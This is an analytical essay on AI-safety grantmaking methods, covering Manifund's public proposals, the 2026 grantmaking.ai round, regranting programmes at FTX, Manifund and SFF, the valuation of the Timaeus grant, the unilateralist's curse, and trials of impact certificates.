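Manifund's proposals already work roughly like this. The applicant posts a public page that describes the project, the people and the budget, and sets both the minimum the project needs to go ahead and the full amount it could use. Anyone with an account can ask questions or criticise the plan in comments below, and the applicant can reply.

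Donors keep money in Manifund accounts and make offers from them. If an applicant asks for $60,000 and needs at least $30,000 to quit a job and start the project, a first offer of $10,000 is committed but doesn't move, because the applicant can't quit for that amount. If a second donor offers $25,000, the project can go ahead with $35,000, and other donors can still add money up to the full $60,000. If offers never reach $30,000, the money stays with the donors and the applicant doesn't quit.

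As a charity, Manifund must check that a project is a lawful use of charitable money before paying, and it can stop one that looks seriously harmful. It leaves donors to decide whether the project is worth the money. That makes its check much lighter than Coefficient's and is one reason it can pay within days. It also means that a single enthusiastic donor can fund a project that everyone else on the page thinks is a waste.

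After payment, the grantee posts progress updates on the same page, so later donors can compare the original plan with what happened. Manifund's process doesn't assign anyone to improve the proposal. Jason Gross's request for $10,000 turned into a $1 million grant at Coefficient, but on Manifund a commenter would have had to suggest the larger grant.

### The grantmaking.ai round

Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, paid for the round and assembled the team. Matt Brooks led the site's development, Melissa Samworth designed it, and Austin Chen of Manifund advised. Manifund also handled the payments and told its readers that people could import an existing Manifund proposal with one click.

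The round opened on 29 June 2026. It offered between $5,000 and $50,000 per project, and people could apply as individuals, without a legal entity. They could also ask for money to change careers or explore an idea, if their earlier work justified it. Applications that arrived by 13 July got priority. Grantees had to promise short public updates every quarter. Applicants also had to update their project pages if another funder paid them while the round was open, which helps donors see who still needs money.

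Three reviewers judged the applications. Gavin Leech, who has a doctorate in AI and co-founded the research firm Arb, was looking for critiques, "critiques of critiques" and "weird maybe-cool ideas", among other things. Ryan Kidd runs MATS. Marcus Abramovitch is a professional trader and poker player who has given more than $1.5 million of his own money to causes he considers high-impact. The team also set aside $100,000 of the budget for the best commenters to regrant, in small budgets, to projects of their choice.

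The round that opened in June was less public than the one the team had described in the spring.

| | Plan, spring 2026 | Terms at launch | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | All public | Mostly public, with some sensitive details private | 581 applications |
| Reviews | All public | Public comments, and private ones that funders could ask to see | Reviewers could see one another's private reviews and scores |
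| Grant size | $5,000 to $50,000 | $5,000 to $50,000 | $30,303 on average |
| Speed | Weeks | Decisions by 28 July | First payments in mid-July, eight offers still pending in early August |
| Later rounds | About $1 million a month if the first went well | Not stated | None announced by 1 November |

According to Manifund's summary of the round's results page, 33 of the 581 applications received grants, which used up the whole $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, 143 were screened out, and the remaining 347 passed the screen but were not endorsed. About 5.7% of applicants received grants, close to the 6.4% in the 2025 round of ACX Grants, which covered different causes and kept its rejected applications private.

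Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, so if all 33 winners were among them, 58 endorsed projects went unfunded. At the average grant size, those would have cost about $1.8 million more. An endorsement may have meant only that a project was worth a look. If it meant that the reviewer would have paid for the project, then this round had more good small projects than grants. That would count against a comment made while the round was open, in which someone replying to the commenter with the full-time job wrote that there seemed to be too much funding and not enough great applicants.

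A public process can still help those 58, because their applications and endorsements stayed online for other donors. The first round of Lightcone Commons, which drew on grantmaking.ai's applications, closed to applicants a few weeks later and was expected to give away about 45 times as much. An applicant who narrowly missed funding in July could therefore be considered again without writing anything new. This is the best practical argument for the public round, although private funds can pass on applications too.

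The payments are public as well. In early August, Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page, the account from which the team paid its grantees, listed 26 projects totaling $797,450. Seven received the maximum of $50,000, and none received less than $10,000. They included a postdoctoral position on ways to verify how companies train frontier AI models ($50,000), a group that wanted to expand the AI safety community in Argentina ($27,000), freedom-of-information requests about catastrophic risks from AI ($20,000), and an econometrician's work on moving into AI ($33,000). The range is wide for a round with three reviewers, though it isn't clear from the titles how many of the grantees the reviewers already knew.

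### How much of the deciding was public

Outsiders could read most of each application, comment on it, and see afterwards who received what funding. For eight of the 26 grants, the payment account also notes where the recommendation came from. Six of these notes name only Leech, and one, on a project to make DNA synthesis safer, names Kidd and Abramovitch. The eighth links to a comment on the project's page. So the reviewers seem, at least sometimes, to have recommended projects individually, without having to agree as a panel.

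The recommendations came mainly from three invited people. All three were already Manifund regrantors, and Abramovitch also runs the Falcon Fund on the same platform. That weakens the claim that one public application reaches many funders, since an applicant who posted on Manifund and then imported the proposal into the round could face the same judges twice. Commenters could control at most a tenth of the money, and that tenth is hard to trace. If the top commenters' $100,000 came from the $1 million that went to the 33 projects, their choices must be among the 33, but none of the eight notes names a commenter as the person who chose the grant.

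Otherwise, the public could influence decisions only through persuasion. After the screening, three people with other jobs had about a month to consider 438 applications, and a helpful comment could have saved them hours. But Manifund's summary of the results counts applications, endorsements and grants, not comments, so it can't show whether readers helped much. According to Manifund, the team wrote in a retrospective published on 14 August 2026 that it had "many ideas for the future" but would need time to settle its plans. The round has produced no count of decisions that changed because of a comment, so there is still little evidence that public comments help.

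One reader, Ethan Cole, had proposed a way to get that evidence. In a comment under *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* on 20 July, he warned that reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on names they recognised. He suggested collecting each reviewer's opinion privately before they read the discussion and comparing it with their opinion afterwards. Brooks agreed the next day and replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' private reviews and scores from one another but had "decided not to this round", and might do so in future.

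Cole suggested that reviewers write down a score before opening the comments, which would have taken little effort. The team could then have counted how often reviewers changed their scores, and in which direction. It could also have checked whether they changed them because a comment contained a new fact or only because other people were enthusiastic. But the first payments had gone out by the time Cole wrote.

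The round hid the reviewers' scores from the public but let reviewers see one another's. Someone worried about herding would instead hide the scores from reviewers until each had made up their mind, then publish them. Experiments with visible scores test how much this matters. The private reviews are a bigger loss to public review than the hidden scores, because outsiders can't correct reasoning they haven't seen or build a record of a reviewer's judgment from favourable reviews alone.

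### The builders' own list of risks

The team published its list of risks because Chris, a commenter on *We're building grantmaking.ai*, asked how much it had analysed the downsides. He pointed out that a public profile for every organisation would probably affect the whole field. The team replied that poor reviews could steer money to harmful projects, public criticism could hurt people and their work, and the site could encourage gaming and popularity contests. It considered all of these risks "manageable with effort and iteration". Chris said he would send his own points privately and post them later, because he was curious whether anyone else would raise them first. This delay was a small-scale version of Cole's precaution, since other readers couldn't copy an opinion they hadn't seen.

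The team had thought hardest about public criticism and still hadn't decided how to handle negative comments, which it considered useful but somewhat risky. It might have an AI system review comments before they appeared, or show critical ones only to funders whose identity it had verified. The round's private comments are close to the second option. They spare applicants public criticism and let reviewers be frank. But an applicant can't answer a criticism that only funders can read, even if it rests on a simple mistake. Readers also lose information if critics comment privately while supporters comment publicly. They can't tell whether a project with two favorable public comments has no critics or five private ones.

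A more basic problem is that public comments can become a popularity contest. An applicant with a large following can ask followers to write endorsements, which gives them an advantage over a little-known newcomer. The $100,000 for top commenters may help by giving knowledgeable people a reason to comment on projects by people they don't know, but it also encourages everyone to write whatever the team counts as a top comment. The strongest protection in the summer round was that comments couldn't direct money. Grants depended on three reviewers, who could ignore a crowd of supporters. This also limits what the public can contribute, because their comments may have no effect. Organised voting is a more serious danger on platforms where votes direct the money.

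Poor reviews are harder to dismiss as a problem that iteration will fix. A bad recommendation on a private platform misleads the funders who read it, while one on a public platform can mislead every donor who arrives later, and the donors the team most wants to attract are those who know the least and so are least able to question it. The team responds that experienced reviewers publish their top picks with explanations and that the site will show which projects are controversial, but the site can show this only if people are willing to disagree in public.

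Some projects shouldn't be public at all. The team accepts that making the field easier to understand could help people both support and attack it. It builds profiles from public sources without being invited, but says it will leave out any person, organisation or project that asks. Applicants in the summer round could keep certain details private. This was enough for some sensitive subjects, since at least three of the 26 listed grants concern biological risks, including one that tests whether attackers can poison the information biological AI agents rely on.

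Hiding a few details doesn't help when the sensitive fact is that someone is applying. The commenter who wanted to quit a full-time job would have had to announce it on a page that their employer could read. People in that position will probably go to a private funder or not apply, and they aren't among the 581.

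## The case for giving individual experts their own budgets

Some promising people never apply for funding, whether the review is open or closed. In autumn 2023 Robert Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, was about to spend his time looking for a job. Joel Becker, who had a regranting budget from Manifund, paid him $7,200 to do five weeks of research instead. Long founded Eleos AI a year later. According to Manifund (2026), Eleos has since raised more than $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a leading AI model. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker counts Long among three grantees who asked for funding only because of him.

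Becker could make the offer because nobody else had to agree to it, whereas a committee member who met Long could only have encouraged him to apply. Manifund (2025) argues that people who decide alone and answer for the result take more speculative bets than committees do. People with their own budgets can also promise money while still getting to know someone, and Manifund can pay the recipient within a week.

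Regrantors also find people a fund's staff would miss. One regrantor for the FTX Future Fund, which tried regranting in 2022, read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay its author, Braden Leach, to work on biosecurity full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, when Leach had not yet answered a job offer from a law firm.

Donors reasonably ask why they should trust part-timers when foundations employ full-time specialists. Manifund's best answer is that part-timers have less money to give away. Someone with $100,000 can spend it on the few best opportunities they know. A professional who has to give away tens of millions will already have funded the obvious choices, so their last $100,000 may do less good even if they are the better judge. Manifund asks regrantors for only about five hours a month, so experts can keep their jobs.

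When regrantors have their own budgets, donors can give more to those who choose well, much as founders who sell a successful startup have more to invest in the next ones. Manifund began doing this early, when *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* announced an extra $50,000 each for Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and Marcus Abramovitch. Their grants were too recent to have produced results, so Manifund based the increases on how promising the grants looked.

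### From the FTX Future Fund to Manifund

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced its regranting programme in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022). It had already invited 21 people and said it wanted grant ideas that its staff would probably miss. By April 2022 it had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and had set aside over $100 million for them. It paid them according to how much they granted and how good the grants were. It judged quality partly by whether the fund later supported the same projects.

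FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million by mid-June. The fund's staff thought they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of these opportunities. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call, which had drawn more than 1,700 applications. Staff also said they would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants by value without deferring to the regrantor. If so, the regrantors were useful mainly for finding projects, and their unusual tastes affected perhaps a fifth of the money.

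The money was less widely spread than one might expect from the number of regrantors. More than half of them had made no grants. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more totalled $23 million, while the 110 grants under $50,000, the part of the programme that resembled early-stage funding, totalled about $2 million.

The fund had also recruited more than 50 people who could recommend grants but had no budget, and it had partly randomised who got which role. Comparing the two groups could have shown whether having a budget makes people better at finding projects. FTX went bankrupt that November, which ended the experiment.

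Manifund revived the idea in 2023, after an anonymous donor who liked the FTX programme offered $1.5 million. Donors give money to Manifund's charity and can choose which regrantors direct it. A regrantor finds a project, or picks one from the public proposals, and writes an explanation for the grant. Manifund pays after the same light check it gives any other proposal.

The FTX fund kept its list of regrantors private, but Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. If a project is too sensitive to publish these details, Manifund sends it to private funders. Regrantors may fund their own projects, but staff examine those grants more closely.

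In its first year, Manifund gave five well-known experts up to about $400,000 each and eleven less prominent people about $50,000 each. The people with smaller budgets were more active. Manifund found that the experts were too busy to look for grants, and that $400,000 was too little to make them rearrange their schedules. Hubinger, who made nine grants, was the exception. Much of the experts' money was still unspent in December. A late rush of recommendations then exceeded the budget, and Manifund had to refuse two grants it would normally have approved.

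In 2026 Manifund also began asking people to regrant their own money. In *Why self-fund your regranting*, it offers its legal and payment services to anyone with at least $50,000 to give. The AI researcher Leo Gao had tried this with a programme of microgrants for unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate over. By mid-2026, when Manifund published *Find funding fast*, he had made ten grants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical safety work.

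### Where Manifund's money went

By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had given about $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, an average of roughly $15,000 per grant. The table shows totals for the 146 grants that Manifund lists for its latest cycle, April 2025 to June 2026. The totals are approximate because the listed amounts are rounded.

| Regrantor | Grants | Total | Largest single grant |
|---|---|---|---|
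| Neel Nanda | 22 | $450,000 | $200,000 |
| Joel Becker | 11 | $351,000 | $100,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | 38 | $215,000 | $20,000 |
| Gavin Leech | 9 | $168,000 | $85,000 |
| Richard Ngo | 3 | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Ethan Perez | 2 | $110,000 | $100,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | 4 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Alexandra Bates | 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Thomas Larsen | 5 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | 7 | $95,000 | $24,000 |
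| Austin Chen | 30 | $92,000 | $10,000 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 10 | $83,000 | $25,000 |
| Two others | 3 | $200 | $100 |

Nanda and Becker directed 40% of the money, while Kidd and Chen made nearly half of the grants with about 15% of it. Three of the first ten regrantors that Manifund announced for 2025 aren't on the list. Several people on it work for AI companies, which is relevant to the risk of industry capture.

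Half of the grants were for about $5,000 or less, and many paid for things like a conference trip or a few months of someone's time. But a quarter of the money went to two organisations that didn't need an expert to discover them: the research group Forethought ($365,000 from five regrantors) and Lightcone Infrastructure ($135,000 from four). Mangla and Larsen both wrote that Lightcone struggles to get money from the usual funders, so their grants may still have filled a funding gap, though not the kind described in the case for local knowledge.

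Becker's own record also complicates the argument from local knowledge. He had expected his unusually large professional network to be his main advantage, but he could trace only one of his eight grants to asking that network for recommendations, and one more, Long's, to something he would have known anyway. He suspected that people don't think of unusual opportunities when asked for names, and that a share of a $50,000 budget was too small for the most ambitious ideas. He was happier with his strategy of moving quickly on grants that were too small or politically awkward for larger funders.

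He also doubted that regrantors could handle much larger budgets. Each knows of a limited number of projects, so the early grants look unusually good and later ones may not. Manifund would therefore have to grow mainly by adding regrantors. Its 13 regrantors gave away about $2 million in 2025, or about $150,000 each. At that rate, it would need about 650 regrantors to distribute $100 million a year, and fewer than half of the FTX fund's first hundred regrantors made a grant within a few months.

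### Regranting in private

The largest regranting programme in AI safety publishes much less. SFF's speculation grants let about 40 people, called Speculators, approve grants without waiting for its main round. SFF (2025) put the typical budget at $400,000 and the average at around $500,000, for a total of about $20 million. That is roughly four times what Manifund's regrantors have given since 2023, though it is money available to spend, not a yearly total. Only 18 of the Speculators had let SFF publish their names.

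Speculators can be as open as they like. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told his blog's readers that Jaan Tallinn was letting him direct $200,000 and invited them to apply (*Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, 2022). But applicants generally send SFF one private application, which any Speculator can choose to fund. A speculation grant also guarantees the applicant consideration in the next main round, so one enthusiastic Speculator can get a project in front of the evaluators.

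SFF's rule for increasing budgets is much more exact than Manifund's. In SFF's example, a Speculator named Alice starts with $200,000 and approves $50,000 for an institute, which leaves her $150,000. In the next main round, the evaluators judge that this $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent on the round's best use. If Alice is an evaluator, SFF excludes her opinion. Tallinn sets the total payback to all Speculators, and in the example he chooses three times the total value the evaluators assign to their grants. Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 and now has $249,000 to direct. With that multiplier, her budget grows whenever the evaluators think her grant did more than a third as much good per dollar as the round's best use.

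The rule rewards Alice soon after she makes the grant, while she still remembers why she made it. But it rewards her for agreeing with the next round's evaluators rather than for being right about the project. If she finds something brilliant that they dislike, her budget shrinks. SFF tells Speculators that they may spend on such projects anyway, and those who don't care about keeping a large budget can do so freely. Those who do care still need the evaluators to agree with them, but a few months after the grant instead of before it.

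### The Timaeus grant

Manifund's most celebrated regrant began with a public proposal in 2023. Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues wanted to spend six months testing developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. They wrote that they had no other funding yet but had sent similar requests to SFF and another private fund.

Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS and knew the work of others on the team. He put in $100,000 and wrote on the page that he believed them capable of tackling the problem. Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd then added money based on his endorsement. Abramovitch also contributed, and the total came to $143,200. The best thing about public regranting is that other funders can use what one regrantor knows privately, as they did here, but it also means that the four regrantors' decisions were not all independent.

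Other regrantors still weren't eager to pay. In Richardson (2025), *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Austin Chen recalls a "game of chicken" among regrantors over Timaeus, the organisation that Hoogland's team became. He says everyone thought it was obviously good, but nobody was sure whose budget should pay for it.

Timaeus launched in October 2023 and received $455,000 from SFF later that autumn. Hoogland told Richardson that Manifund's money let the team start months earlier, and that he was fairly sure the public support had helped win over SFF and others. Coefficient followed with grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new research organisation that also took in researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. In July Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient. Coefficient's chief executive called it the funder's biggest grant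 yet for technical AI safety, according to *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (Pirate Wires, 2026).

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a multiple of about 53. Multiplying the regrantors' $143,200 by 53 gives $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting in its whole history.

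Manifund chose this example because it had succeeded. That matters less than usual here, since a single grant worth as much as the entire budget would make the programme worthwhile even if every other grant had failed. The calculation itself has more serious problems.

Of the $160 million, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and need for computing power, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. A startup's early investors own a smaller fraction each time it sells new shares. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself every year, but doesn't subtract what later backers would have bought in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If Timaeus had sold 20% each year, a common figure for startups, the first backers would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original share.

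| Calculation | Multiple | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's | 53 | $7.6 million |
| Counting only the certain $108 million | 36 | $5.2 million |
| Allowing for later share sales | 27 | $3.9 million |
| Making both changes | 18 | $2.6 million |

With both changes, the regrant repays half the budget. The result also depends heavily on the 20% credited to Timaeus. Manifund considers that figure conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but nobody can measure the right share.

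Treating a grant as a return is a more serious mistake. An investor who sells shares for $7.6 million can spend that money, but Coefficient's grant gave the regrantors nothing to spend. The grant is a cost that Resolution's research still has to justify. Counting grants as returns would also make a group that needs a lot of computing power look more valuable than one that produced the same research for less money.

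The same method would value SFF's $455,000 at about $24 million. So a closed process found the same project within months, put in three times as much money, and would have earned the same multiple. The example can therefore show that regranting was faster, but not that it picks better projects than closed review. Richardson, who worked for Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway. In that case the regrant gave Timaeus a few months' head start and a public endorsement, which is a very good result for $143,200 but far less than a fifth of Resolution.

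### Regrants that disappointed

If regranting works by finding a few great projects among many speculative ones, a fair number of regrants should have failed. Manifund says much more about the successes than the failures. For its 2026 appeal, it asked an AI model to rank its past regrants in hindsight and publicised six of the top eight, though it could also have asked for the bottom eight.

Richardson's more candid review names three regrants, together worth $550,000, as poor fits for the programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, an established research group, for a benchmark (a standard test of AI models) whose details were confidential. Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication run by his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group that Richardson feared was growing too fast. Gleave stood by his grant, and Hendrycks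 objected that his publication was only weeks old.

Chen added that the three grants were a poor use of regranting, though not necessarily bad grants. He noticed that one extremely busy person had made all three, and that they were large grants to organisations that already had money. A donor who wanted to support such organisations could have given to them directly.

Even one of Richardson's favourite grants was mildly disappointing. Gavin Leech received money to update his survey of AI safety research in 2024. The new survey got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition, and a planned report for policymakers was never produced. Nanda, who had helped to fund it, was less sure than Richardson that the grant had been particularly good. Neither the review nor the 2026 appeal names a regrant that produced nothing. Every grant is public, so an outsider could check all 201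 projects, and donors would learn far more from that than from another account of Timaeus.

### When one enthusiast is enough

Suppose 13 regrantors, the number Manifund had in 2025, each consider an unusual proposal, and each independently has a 10% chance of funding it. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.9^13, or about 25%, so the project has about a 75% chance of getting money. If the same 13 people sat on a panel that required a majority, the project's chance would be about one in 10,000. Some panels try to recover part of this advantage with golden tickets. There is also some evidence from ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, on how well individuals use such freedom.

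Real regrantors don't all look at every proposal. If only five of the 13 read this one, its chance of funding falls to 41%. Their opinions also overlap, so if one of them dislikes a project, the others probably will too. Unusual projects still do much better than they would with a panel, and their chances improve as the number of regrantors grows. With 40 independent Speculators, this project's chance would be above 98%.

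The same calculation applies to a harmful project that each regrantor has a 10% chance of mistaking for a good one. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a well-meaning group can take an action that affects everybody, and each member estimates the action's value with some error. The person with the highest estimate is the most likely to act, and has often made the largest error in the action's favour. As the group grows, somebody is more likely to act when nobody should, even if everyone is careful.

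Bostrom and his colleagues advise people in this position to conform more. They could discuss the evidence before acting, let the group decide, or lower their own estimates because others have had the same chance and held back. Each of the 13 regrantors would have to cut their own chance of funding the harmful project from 10% to about 0.8% to bring the group's chance down to 10%. Regrantors that cautious would also turn down most of the good but unusual projects they are supposed to find.

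For most regrants this isn't worth it. If a $5,000 travel grant achieves nothing, the donor loses only $5,000. The curse matters for the few projects that could hurt people other than the donor and grantee, for example by provoking a political backlash or speeding up dangerous research. The Epoch grant may be one of them. Richardson worried that a good benchmark would help AI companies train more capable models, and couldn't tell how serious the risk was because the proposal disclosed so little. Aschenbrenner could commit the $200,000 without persuading anyone who shared that worry.

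The usual safeguard against harmful grants is a veto by the platform. The FTX fund's staff checked each regrant for possible harm, usually within 72 hours, and stopped some. Manifund can refuse a grant for any reason, although it promises to defer strongly to its regrantors. A competent veto would stop most harmful projects and still let most good ones through. Suppose staff recognised 80% of harmful projects and wrongly blocked 10% of good ones. A harmful project's chance of funding would fall from 75% to 15%, while a good project with the same initial chance would fall only to 67%.

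Manifund's staff would find it hard to review a grant competently in a few days. Manifund delegates decisions because regrantors know their fields better than its staff do, and it admits in its review of 2023 that this makes regrantors' choices very hard for it to judge. Staff can spot an illegal payment or an obvious conflict of interest much more easily than a subtle danger in an unfamiliar field, so their veto is least effective for the projects where a regrantor's expertise matters most.

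A veto also works only if it comes before the payment. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth over public statements it found objectionable. According to Manifund, he had already received a speculation grant.

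## The case for paying after results: impact certificates

In closed review, public review and regranting, funders commit money before anyone knows whether a project will work. A funder that waits until the work is finished can choose to pay only for projects that succeeded. Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) argues that judging finished work is much easier than predicting whether it will succeed. Predicting which disease project will succeed takes expertise, but anyone can tell that penicillin worked and flying cars didn't.

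Work still needs money while it is going on, so supporters of retroactive funding want investors to provide it in return for a share of whatever a later funder pays. This gives investors a financial reason to look for overlooked people. Shares in a famous team's project are expensive because they are in demand, but someone who has worked with a gifted, unknown programmer can buy into that person's project cheaply. The investor doesn't have to persuade a committee and, unlike most regrantors, loses their own money if they choose badly.

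Funders would also have less to read. Impact Markets, a team that ran an early marketplace for such shares, estimated that a funder who expects one grantee in ten to succeed could cut its work tenfold by assessing only the successes. That is optimistic, because people whose projects partly succeeded will ask for money too. The team argued more convincingly that there could be far more investors than grantmakers, and that investors could know people whom grantmakers never meet, in other countries and professions.

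### From certificates to a market

In *Why Certificates?*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made an early case for selling the credit for good work. Someone who had done useful work would issue a certificate for it, which a donor could buy. Christiano and Grace bought a few certificates themselves in 2015.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version for public goods such as free software in *Retroactive Public Goods Funding* (2021). He reasoned that people agree more easily about what has been useful than about what will be. Alexander also credits him with a way to reassure investors that a later funder with no competitors won't get them to undercut one another. The funder announces what it thinks the whole project is worth and buys any share at that valuation for as long as it holds that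 opinion.

Manifund's founders started it to build such a market, and its *Impact certificates* explains the steps. A founder posts a project and the minimum it needs, say $5,000. Each investor offers an amount and states a value for the whole project. Manifund accepts offers from the highest valuation down until all the shares are sold, and every buyer pays the price set by the lowest accepted valuation. Suppose the offers are $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000, $3,000 at $8,000, $2,000 at $6,000 and $3,000 at $5,000. The first three investors get all the shares at a valuation of $6,000, and the founder gets $6,000. As with Manifund's ordinary proposals, nobody pays if the offers fall short of the minimum.

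Investors can trade their shares while the founder works. After the project ends, a funder can offer to buy them. An investor who paid $3,000 for half the shares receives $9,000 if the funder values the project at $18,000. A founder who kept some shares can sell those too.

The benefit to the funder is less obvious. A small investor, writing in *Manifund prediction markets but charity*, doubts that anyone can meaningfully buy the credit for a project when everybody knows who did the work and who paid for it. The investor argues that the funder is really paying for future projects, because investors who make a profit have more money to invest and a reason to find other projects the funder will like. Investors are therefore betting on the funder's taste, and they have no financial reason to back a valuable project if no later funder will recognise its value.

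### A project that needs $10,000

Suppose a founder needs $10,000 and raises it by selling all the shares to one investor. The investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a later funder will pay $60,000 for the result and an 80% chance that nobody will pay. The investor therefore expects to get back 0.2 × $60,000 = $12,000 on average, a profit of $2,000. Someone who put the chance at 10% would expect only $6,000 and refuse, so the project goes to the person who knows enough to be confident in it.

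The funder can gain too. An investor who backs five such projects spends $50,000 and expects one success. If the funder's staff would have picked winners only 10% of the time, they would have spent $100,000 on ten grants to get one success, so paying the investor $60,000 saves $40,000. If the staff could choose as well as the investor, they would have spent only $50,000 on five grants, so waiting costs an extra $10,000. Certificates make sense only where investors know more than the funder, which is plausible for applicants nobody in the funder's circle has met.

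The investor's expected profit is small. If the founder keeps a quarter of the shares, the investor expects only $9,000 back and won't invest. If the later funder takes three years to pay, the expected $12,000 is a return of about 6% a year, with an 80% chance of losing everything. An investor who wants 15% a year would need the later funder to pay about $76,000. Timaeus took nearly three years to get from its first regrant to Resolution's $160 million, and much research takes longer to show its value.

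Certificates are a bad deal for a funder when a project is obviously good. If everyone can see that $10,000 will produce something worth $60,000, a grant costs $10,000, while buying the finished result could cost $60,000. The difference goes to the founder or to whoever bought the shares first. One of Alexander's reviewers mentioned an excellent AI safety researcher on an ordinary six-figure salary whose work big foundations might value at $10 million a year. If the certificate market succeeded, the foundations might have to pay closer to $10 million for the same research. Alexander disliked every solution he could think of for this problem.

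He proposed that later funders in a 2024 market pay what they would have granted beforehand, divided by the chance of success they would have given the project. If a fund would have granted $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well, it pays $40,000 if the conference does go well. A commenter on Manifund's announcement noticed that this conflicts with Manifund's own example, in which the foundation pays the full amount the result is worth to it. For the obviously good project, the foundation would pay $10,000 under the first rule and $60,000 under the second. An investor who doesn't know which rule a funder will use can't work out what a share is worth.

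### Four trials

Alexander wanted to run a whole round of ACX Grants this way, but Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* first set up a lower-stakes test. In early 2023, investors put $33,220 into 18 forecasting projects, and Alexander promised to spend at least $20,000 on the results. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and he offered the median of their figures.

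As Astral Codex Ten reported, only one of the 18 projects made money for its investors at those prices, which totaled $21,125. Alexander and Austin Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. Founders who had kept shares got part of that money. Two of them were due a combined $4,324, so investors as a group lost at least 19%.

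The one clear winner fits the case for certificates well. Max Morawski planned to teach rationality workshops at the University of Maryland and expected about ten students. An investor, Benjamin Cosman, bought the whole project for $300. Sixty students came, and Cosman received $7,500. Morawski had kept no shares, so he earned nothing from the success, though Alexander invited him to claim some of his other expenses.

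Even then, knowing the result didn't settle its value. Alexander arrived at about $100,000 by estimating how many students would stay committed, how many would have found the movement anyway, and how much good the rest might do. He distrusted the figure because, by the same reasoning, education would beat every other kind of grant. Most of the judges chose values between $5,000 and $10,000. A paper on AI alignment would raise the same difficulty, since everyone can read it and still disagree about whether it made anyone safer.

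Investors also missed a successful project. Nobody bought shares in the Base Rate Times, a news site built on prediction markets, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful project in the round. The largest investment, $8,000, was for betting-market subsidies that the judges didn't much want. Alexander, who gave the trial four out of ten, called this disagreement "pretty damning", since investors were supposed to predict what the later funders would value.

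The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta's attempt to build an impact market for journalism in India. Four suggested fairly low sums, while Marcus Abramovitch, then Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, suggested $50,000. An average would have given Mehta at least $10,000, but the median gave him $1,000. His project was unfinished, so the judges were again having to predict its results, and Alexander thought they had fallen back on the usual suspicion of strange, ambitious ideas. Alexander let Mehta and his main investor choose between taking the $1,000 and waiting to sell later for between $0 and $10,000.

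Manifund's next attempt used an AI essay contest for which Open Philanthropy had offered $225,000 in prizes. Manifund invited entrants to sell shares in their possible winnings. Only five essays got certificates, none of them by a winner, and Manifund scored the trial two out of ten. It had asked too late for an official partnership. The writers had also finished their essays before any investor could help, so the money couldn't have made new work possible.

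A third trial funded projects useful to Manifold's users. The later funder made offers every month so that founders would get feedback sooner. Its staff based these offers only on the work done so far, and nobody accepted one until the last round. The staff took part less each month and finished the final evaluation a month late. They paid $16,000 to 12 projects. The best of these had received nothing from investors, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well.

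### The 2024 market and its missing buyers

The largest trial came with ACX Grants 2024. Alexander first gave $1.35 million to 33 of about 350 applicants. Those he turned down could then look for investors on Manifund. Astral Codex Ten reported that about 140 were interested and eligible, of whom 44 had completed the paperwork when the market opened. Twelve projects reached their minimum and raised about $50,000 in total, an average of roughly $4,000 each, compared with about $41,000 for the direct grants.

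This was a hard test because Alexander had already chosen the obvious winners. It was also the right test, since supporters say investors can find good projects that a funder has missed. According to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, the projects that reached their minimum included the first year of AI Safety Tokyo, the sort of small group this kind of funding should help.

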